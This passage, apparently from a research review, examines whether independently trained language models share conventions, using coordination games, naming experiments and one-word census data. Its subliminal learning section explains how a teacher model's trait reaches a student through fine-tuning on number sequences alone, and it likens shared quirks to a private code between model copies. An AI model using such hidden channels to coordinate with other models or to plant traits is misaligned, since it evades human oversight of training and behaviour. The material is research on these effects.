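Bob's threshold is much lower. Once he sees a light, guessing is better than declining if p is above 0.525. At p = 0.6, Alice should remove the wall, but if she uses the light anyway, Bob should still guess, so the pair's safety depends mostly on Alice's decision.

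### Two "natural" codes

Hayler and colleagues tested models in two ways. "Text agents" read a description of the game and chose each move during play. "Code agents" wrote a program in advance that covered both roles. The researchers told both kinds of agent that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim to do well with them.

As a text agent, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it coordinated well with its own copies. In one game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently preferable and considered the guaranteed 5. It then chose "on" for the cat, on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural convention was "on" for the dog, as a sort of active warning, and guessed wrong. Overall, pairs of different models scored well below 5.

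Three other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on whichever animal they saw. One likely reason is that a text agent sees only one animal per game, so it treats "on" as meaning the cat when it sees a cat and the dog when it sees a dog. The signal then carries no information, and Bob is right half the time whatever code he uses. Two copies of Grok averaged −0.75, while two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5, largely because GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three-quarters of its games.

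Two copies of one model have the same weights, so every alignment score between them is perfect. If a model consistently treats one code as natural, it should be able to score 10 with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues so told the models that their partner was an identical instance, but this made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light for either animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two smaller models that had almost always removed the wall before, now did so only about half the time when the animal was a dog.

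This is strong evidence against the last two steps of the argument from convergence. Different networks cannot be more alike than a network and its copy, and even copies often failed to give the light the same meaning. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with its copies because it had a stable habit. GPT-5.2 lacked one as a text agent, even though the weights were identical in both roles.

The wording of the game also affected what the models did, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B ended the game more often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B end the game even more often.

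The code agents show each model's habits more clearly, because a program has to specify what the light means for both animals. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
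| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each consistently used one code, but other models often used the opposite one. The other three models did not consistently use one code, although the middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model. The average score between different models, −0.51, is about what they would get by picking codes at random.

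### Newer models and longer reasoning

More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B handled the standard game well, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did badly. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 when Hayler and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. Longer reasoning made GPT-5 mini more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist.

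Three newer models moved in the other direction. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 0% | 26% |
| Medium | 6% | 13% | 46% |
| High | 11% | 74% | 49% |

Opus 5 improved greatly with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two models that always used the light would do better than 5 if they shared a code, but the table does not record each model's code, so these rates can't be read as scores.

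A smaller test included some newer models, pairing Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 for five games with each choice of Alice and Bob. The average score across pairs of different models was about 2.9, still below the safe 5. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice, it scored 5 in all 20 games, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time. Gemini 3 Pro had always relied on the light. The newer version did better because it stopped using the signal, so its higher score is not evidence that models are coming to agree on what the light means. Stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, and they may behave differently.

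### When alphabetical order is enough

Code agents from different companies did find a common signalling code in another game, Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before responding. If both choose B, they score 8 whatever the cards. The first player can instead use A and C to tell the second which card she holds. The second can then always find a response that earns them 10, but they score 0 if he misreads the signal. Signalling therefore beats choosing B only if the players share a code with probability above 0.8.

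That is a higher threshold than in Cat and Dog, yet programs by different models averaged 9.53. Nearly all of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2, which follows the usual order of letters and numbers. The reverse code would have worked equally well, so this is a case of separately developed models giving an arbitrary signal the same meaning.

The same approach failed in Cat and Dog because the models ordered the signals differently. Cat comes before dog in the alphabet. Many models put "on" before "off", as in "on/off switch", and so used "on" for the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and so used "off" for the cat. Alphabetical order also puts "off" first. The order of the animals depends on the language too, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). If an English-speaking model and a German-speaking one both sorted the animals alphabetically and agreed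 on the order of the signals, they would always give each signal opposite meanings.

A ten-round version of the game produced three incompatible codes. Alice had to tell Bob whether the correct lever was blue or red by showing a square or a circle. The description listed the levers as blue and red, and the signals as square and circle. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the lists in order and used the square for blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically and used the circle for blue. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the lever once, which lowered the score, and then show a square if the lever was the same as before and a circle if it had changed. Programs by different models averaged about 25 points out of 100, half of what they would have earned by revealing the lever in every round.

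Alphabetical order can also mislead models when the payoffs favor a different code. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, can always score 10. GPT-5.2 found it, but Claude Opus 4.5 kept A for card 1, and programs by different models averaged only 6.5. Hayler and colleagues saw the same conflict when they offered one lever that paid slightly more than the others and another marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably took the better-paid lever, while Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Bacharach and Stahl's theory does not resolve this kind of conflict between payoffs and other cues.

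Text agents did not repeat the success in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Copies of GPT-5.2 and of Grok 4.1 Fast, choosing one move at a time, failed in about a fifth of their games and averaged slightly less than the safe score of 8. So the models could work out the alphabetical code when they planned both roles together, but did not apply it consistently when each copy played one role.

Text agents did much better when a signal resembled what it stood for. In Hint–Guess, each card has a number and a letter, and one player shows a card from her hand to indicate one in her partner's. Showing 1B to mean 1B is the obvious choice, but some hints have to be worked out by elimination. If the hinter holds 1A and 3C and the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the hinter would show 1A to mean 1A, so 3C must mean 2B, although the two cards have nothing in common. Four models from different companies, paired with each other,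 won every game in the three simpler kinds of case and 92 per cent in the hardest kind, which combined resemblance with elimination. Code agents did poorly at the same game because they ignored resemblance and matched cards by their position in a sorted list.

### Levers with private numbers

The game Permuted Levers removes shared labels. Two players choose among five identical levers for ten rounds and score a point whenever they choose the same one. Each player sees the levers under her own random numbering, so "lever 1" means different things to the two of them. After each round, each player can see which lever her partner pulled.

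The first round is a one-in-five guess, but players who follow the logic of Haller and Crawford can be certain of matching by the third. If they miss, three levers remain untouched, and both can choose among those at random. If they miss again, only one untouched lever is left, and both can identify it. This strategy averages

⅕ × 10 + ⅘ × (⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 8) ≈ 8.7 points.

Programs by different models averaged about 5.5. Copies of GPT-5.2 and of Grok 4.1 Fast, playing as text agents, averaged 7.2 and 6.1.

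Unusually, programs scored lower with copies of themselves, about 4.6 on average, than with other models' programs. Many switched to whichever lever their partner had just pulled. If both players do this, they swap levers and miss again. One has to stay while the other moves, and two identical programs may have no way to decide which. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged only 2.3 with copies of themselves but 9.2 with programs the model wrote in other runs, which is about the best possible score for players who have to guess in the first round.

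A game about passing in a narrow tunnel had a similar difficulty. Choosing who goes first is much like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player travelling right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first. Each model described its rule as one that other designers would arrive at independently.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, looked more broadly at what copies of a model can do together. They told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves, had each pair play one round without communicating, and rotated the option labels between trials. On their scale, 0 is the worst outcome that symmetric equilibrium play would produce and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna came close in four. Smaller open models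 usually scored above 0 when they had to choose the same option, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones, because the copies kept making the same choice.

This is weaker evidence about arbitrary choices than it first appears. Sinishaw and colleagues do not say whether both copies saw the labels in the same order. If they did, the copies could have matched by each choosing the first label. They also do not say whether every way of matching earned the same reward. If one earned more, it would have stood out without any convention.

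### A written rule against arbitrary codes

Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by giving every model the same written principle. The principle was to avoid any action that depends on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on roles the players could just as well swap. With this principle, every pair of text agents they tested in Cat and Dog removed the wall and scored 5. Programs written by different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46.

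The principle stops the models from using the light, so it doesn't help them agree on what the light means. This lowers scores when a code would have worked. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average score between different models' programs fell from 9.53 to 7.10 because the principle discouraged the alphabetical code they already shared. In the ten-round lever game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 96 points as text agents, since they could establish a code early and keep to it. With the principle, they paid to reveal the lever in every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to relying on codes that fail badly with unfamiliar partners.

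An automated search for better principles produced a shorter one, which recommends actions that make sense under several readings of the situation. This shorter principle improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the handwritten one did. Showing the models examples of good play in other games was less reliable than the handwritten principle. In Cat and Dog it raised the average for different models from about 2.9 to 4.8, but some pairs still misread each other.

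Independent developers have to agree beforehand on whichever principle they use. The same was true of the random network that Treutlein and colleagues distributed to break ties. A general principle is easier to justify than a random network, and it covers games that nobody has thought of, but two developers who each wrote their own principle might write incompatible ones.

### Conventions that grow out of repeated play

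Models settle on an arbitrary name much more easily when they can learn from earlier rounds. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 copies of one model and repeatedly paired the copies at random. Each copy picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, the whole group came to use a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds.

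Any letter could have won, but each model's groups had favourites, and these differed between models. In some cases the favourites emerged only through play. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, it was close to even, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. Its reactions to past rounds, however, depended on the letters:

| First round (own choice, partner's choice) | Second round | Next choice |
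|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, M | M, 85% of the time |
| Q, M | M, Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are identical except that Q and M are swapped, so a player who ignored names would have the same percentage in both rows. Small asymmetries like this add up over many interactions until most groups settle on M.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may just have been applying what they had read about such games. When they described the game to 14 models and asked about it, most recognized a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a player can't predict which name will win just by recognizing the game. Knowledge of such games may well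 explain why the groups reach agreement at all, but it can't explain why different models favour different letters.

Larger groups sharpen these differences between models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured how four models respond to every possible short history and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. Given the words "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama models settled on "his", even though the individual models had started with nearly identical preferences. As groups grew, chance mattered less, and above a certain size all groups of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word. Two large groups built on different models could therefore reliably settle on opposite conventions.

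Groups that mix different models can still agree, because their members influence each other. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from one family in a group, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. At the start, each model's memory contained only its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". In all seven families they tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. Stronger models tended to repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, so they were harder to sway. When the group instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, it adopted their labels 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, close to the one-third each expected by chance.

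## Where the agreement comes from

Ballestero et al. and the Artificial Hivemind study both found that language models from different companies often give the same answer when any answer would do. The cause of this agreement determines whether a system with a different history would give that answer too. The world may make some answers stand out to any system that models it well. Human writing may favour certain answers, which models then learn. Or developers may train their models so similarly that the models acquire the same habits.

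These explanations make different predictions when only the text changes or only the training changes:

| Source of the agreement | Separate text about the same world, similar training | Same text, different training |
|---|---|---|
| The world | survives | survives |
| Human text | falls as the texts diverge | survives |
| Training methods | survives | falls |

In practice the explanations overlap. Human text describes the world, and fine-tuning a model means choosing more text for it to learn from.

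### One-word answers from 105 models

For *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 requests for a single word. Ninety-five of the requests named a category, such as trees or tools, and the other was to pick any word. The models answered nearly every request eight times. For 28 of the requests, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of replies, as with the Sahara for deserts (99 per cent), the hammer for tools (95) and Toyota for car brands (94). The median share for the leading answer was 58 per cent, and the lowest was 23 per cent, for honesty among virtues.

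When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 replies, or 46 per cent. The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times. Two replies drawn at random would therefore match at least 21 per cent of the time.

Parikh used a word-frequency list to test the simplest explanation based on text, that models repeat whichever word they have read most often. The most common answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92 per cent of the replies about vegetables and "potato" only 4 of 828. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models picked. If models chose among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would average 12 per cent of replies, but it averaged 63 per cent. Text could still be the source, because a word's overall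 frequency is different from how often writers offer it as an example. Recipes often mention potatoes without presenting them as a typical vegetable.

Parikh also compared 20 of the categories with a survey from around 2004, in which American students listed members of each category. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' replies and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. For trees, 95 per cent of the models' replies and 31 per cent of the students' first answers were oak. For fruit, 14 per cent of students listed oranges first, but oranges appeared in only 3 of 828 replies from models.

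The models' favourites also often differed from the students'. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the two groups shared a favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories with complete data, although 92 per cent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had given. Some of the difference comes from the students' circumstances, since two-thirds of them named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 replies. The students were also a narrow group, and making a list is a different task from giving one word. Still, models evidently do more than copy the distribution of human answers. Something makes them concentrate on the same few of the answers people give.

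### What fine-tuning adds

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so Parikh could look for the stage at which the common answers appear. Parikh measured how surprising each copy's answers were, given the replies of the 105 models. An answer with a share p of those replies scores −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a quarter of them scores 2 bits and one with an eighth scores 3.

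For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average was 5.88 bits in the base model, which has only had its initial training on text. It fell to 2.44 bits after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example requests and answers. This drop of 3.44 bits means that the model's typical answer after fine-tuning was about eleven times as common among the other models as its typical answer before. The two later stages barely changed the average (2.18 and 2.15 bits). Supervised fine-tuning also moved the models the most towards the common answers in the two other model series with copies from each stage.

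Part of that step is just learning to answer questions, which base models do badly, so Parikh also checked the probabilities that base models assign to the leading answers (usually about six) in each category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. This suggests that base models already usually favour the most common answer, and fine-tuning makes them give it consistently.

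Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, came to a similar conclusion using metaphors. When they gave base models the start of a metaphor about time ("time is …"), the completions varied widely. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, the models settled on favourites:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
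| doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

OLMo and Qwen would choose the same metaphor for time in at least 65 per cent of cases. Llama and OLMo would match in at most 24 per cent, even if all of Llama's other answers were "thief" and all of OLMo's other answers were "river". Both metaphors are old and familiar. The training text apparently supplied a few candidates, and the details of each model's training influenced which one it preferred.

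In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to 48–92 per cent of answers. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but repeating it five to seven times did.

These results suggest that most shared favourites come from the initial training text, though that text may already include assistants' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting because its initial training contained more material resembling instructions. If repeated examples can establish a new favourite, developers with similar fine-tuning data could also give their models the same favourite, even one that ordinary text would not have produced.

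The models' agreement on "serendipity" may come partly from text that other models wrote. When Parikh asked the OLMo 3.1 32B base model to pick a word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 replies. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose the word in 14 per cent of replies. The word is rare in the fine-tuning data, occurring in 395 of 2.15 million examples. But some of those examples show a model using an invented tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The link between these examples and the model's choice is only a correlation, and a smaller OLMo model never gave the word at any stage of training.

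Two DeepSeek models descend from one base model, so comparing them comes close to testing how different training affects models that learned from the same text. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories, so shared text doesn't guarantee that models will favour the same answers. The later model, V3.2, was one of the least conventional of the 105 models, while the earlier one, V3-0324, was fairly typical. Much of this difference in conventionality came from V3.2 varying its answers more, and the gap between their scores shrank from 1.62 to 0.55 bits when Parikh requested each model's most likely answer.

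### Sameness in thirteen languages

The census was in English, so the answers models favoured could reflect habits of English-language text. The multilingual study by Davey and colleagues partly tests this. It found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language but Basque. Comparing models with people also largely addresses Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to similarity scores, because people's answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary too.

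Davey and colleagues also asked why the effect is stronger in some languages. For each language, they took the similarity between repeated answers from one model and subtracted the similarity between different people's answers. The difference ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. A model's skill at translating into a language predicted the difference, and models repeated themselves more in languages they handled better. The number of Wikipedia articles in the language, the complexity of its word forms and how finely the models split its words did not reliably predict the difference. Some of the smallest models' answers looked diverse in Japanese and Basque only because they were incoherent.

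Sameness therefore occurs outside English too, but this doesn't show what causes it. A model that knows a language well has learned more of that language's typical answers, which fits the text explanation, but it has probably also had more fine-tuning in the language, which fits the training explanation. Davey and colleagues note that the Aya Expanse models, which had extensive multilingual fine-tuning, gave less varied answers in most languages, and they speculate that the more varied OLMo 2 and Mistral models had lighter post-training. They did not vary either factor themselves. The requests also differed between languages, so the study doesn't show whether the most common answers in Polish are the same as those in Vietnamese.

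### Similar representations from separate data

Experiments on representations can separate the explanations more cleanly because researchers can train small models from scratch. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. They used image classifiers, small language models and networks that compress and reconstruct pictures. In nearly all cases, CKA rose with the overlap in training examples.

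They then kept the pictures the same and varied the task. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest overlap between tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. At the highest, both had to identify the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA rose again, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that shared tasks make networks' representations more similar. However, the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 and 10 classes for the first pair of networks to 800 for the last. Some of the increase could come from learning finer distinctions rather than from sharing a task.

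The two networks in the first experiment had no training examples in common, but each learned from one half of the same collection, such as different passages of Shakespeare, so their training was only weakly independent. All the pairs also shared an architecture, which may itself contribute to the agreement. Among the four language models that Cárdenas Piepereit compared, CKA was higher between models of the same basic design, regardless of developer, although mKNN showed no clear difference.

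Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, provide a much stronger test of separate text. They compared models that had each learned a single language from separate text, with no shared vocabulary. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA was 0.78 when they matched sentences with their translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. With matched sentences, CKA was higher for closely related languages (0.82 for English and German, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic) and increased with the amount of training text. These models had a common design, but the result also held for five larger models from different research groups.

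This similarity affected the models' output. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's internal states to the German model's. They then inserted a rotated English state into the German model while it completed a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model's prediction changed to the English model's answer.

Shared structure can therefore survive a complete change of text, so overlapping documents cannot be its only cause. It is harder to tell whether the structure comes from the world or from human culture, because German and English texts describe the same cities, wars and recipes, and people constantly translate between the two. Representations are more similar for related languages, which suggests that the form of the language also contributes, as the artificial languages of Doshi and colleagues would lead us to expect.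 Unlike a question about a capital, a request to name a tree has no single correct answer.

### Traits that pass between relatives

Some shared content has no apparent basis in the world or in human text. The best evidence for it is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

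Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, and a simplified case shows how it works. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ + d be the teacher's weights after a small change that makes it love owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

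η JᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

dᵀ(η JᵀJd) = η ‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including the part of the change that concerns owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student learns. Feng and colleagues trained students on the output of a teacher model that favoured cats. The students named the cat 87 per cent of the time when they learned through a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that can change a model in only a few directions, but 3 per cent of the time when all their weights could change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of such adapters,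 but Feng and colleagues also obtained it without an adapter by using far more data. Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is fragile is more convincing. One student, fine-tuned under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under the same instruction and in 13 per cent without it.

Researchers disagree about whether the models must be related. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same internal links between a preference and its side effects on numbers. If training on similar data does not produce those links, only a shared starting point can. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

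*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between unrelated models, using small base models and a very large number of runs. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in those runs.

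| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 points |
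| OLMo: the text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer evidently does not require a common starting point, but it was much stronger between copies of one model. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights, so a model's ancestry here includes its training text. The weak transfer between unrelated models suggests that training on similar text creates some of the same links between animals and numbers.

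In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But the training data included probabilities for animal names, so the preference was partly visible in it. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

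Subliminal learning differs from coordination between strangers because the student trains on thousands of the teacher's outputs. It is still relevant because the link between owls and certain numbers works rather like a private code, which a model's copies share and other models mostly lack. Parikh found a weaker sign of shared ancestry in the census. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. The models' general tendencies to give common or rare answers would account for about 43.

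### What could survive a separate history

None of these studies compared two capable systems with entirely separate histories, so any claim about such systems is partly inference. Of the features they might share, the broad organization of meaning has the best support, because models of unrelated languages already share much of it. But this evidence comes only from human languages and from networks with similar designs and training objectives.

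The systems could also still agree on answers that follow from a simple rule and a shared fact, such as the highest mountain or the smallest positive number. This is an inference from what they would know. But they would have to choose the same rule, as would strangers who share only physics.

Two histories should share typical examples only as far as they resemble each other, which is again an inference. Cultures that both build with wood and nails might well agree on the hammer. The oak is a likely answer only where people write about oaks, and Toyota depends on the history of one company. "Serendipity" is probably the least likely of the census favourites to be shared, because it is rare in ordinary text and a base model never chose it.

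Arbitrary codes are even less likely to carry over between unrelated systems. Using A for card 1 and C for card 2 depends on a common alphabet and a habit of matching lists in order, so by the symmetry argument, two systems that share neither would agree only half the time. There is direct evidence that links like the one between owls and numbers weaken sharply outside a model's own lineage.

Models trained only on old text could test some of these inferences. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, with cut-off dates between 1875 and 1930. A model whose text ends in 1913 cannot name Toyota, which did not yet exist, but it could name the oak or pick "serendipity". Researchers would need to prompt the base versions, or versions fine-tuned only on text from the period, because fine-tuning on modern example answers could introduce modern favourites. If these models and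 modern ones both named the oak, the cause could still be the English literature in both sets of training text. A model trained only on Chinese text would test that better.
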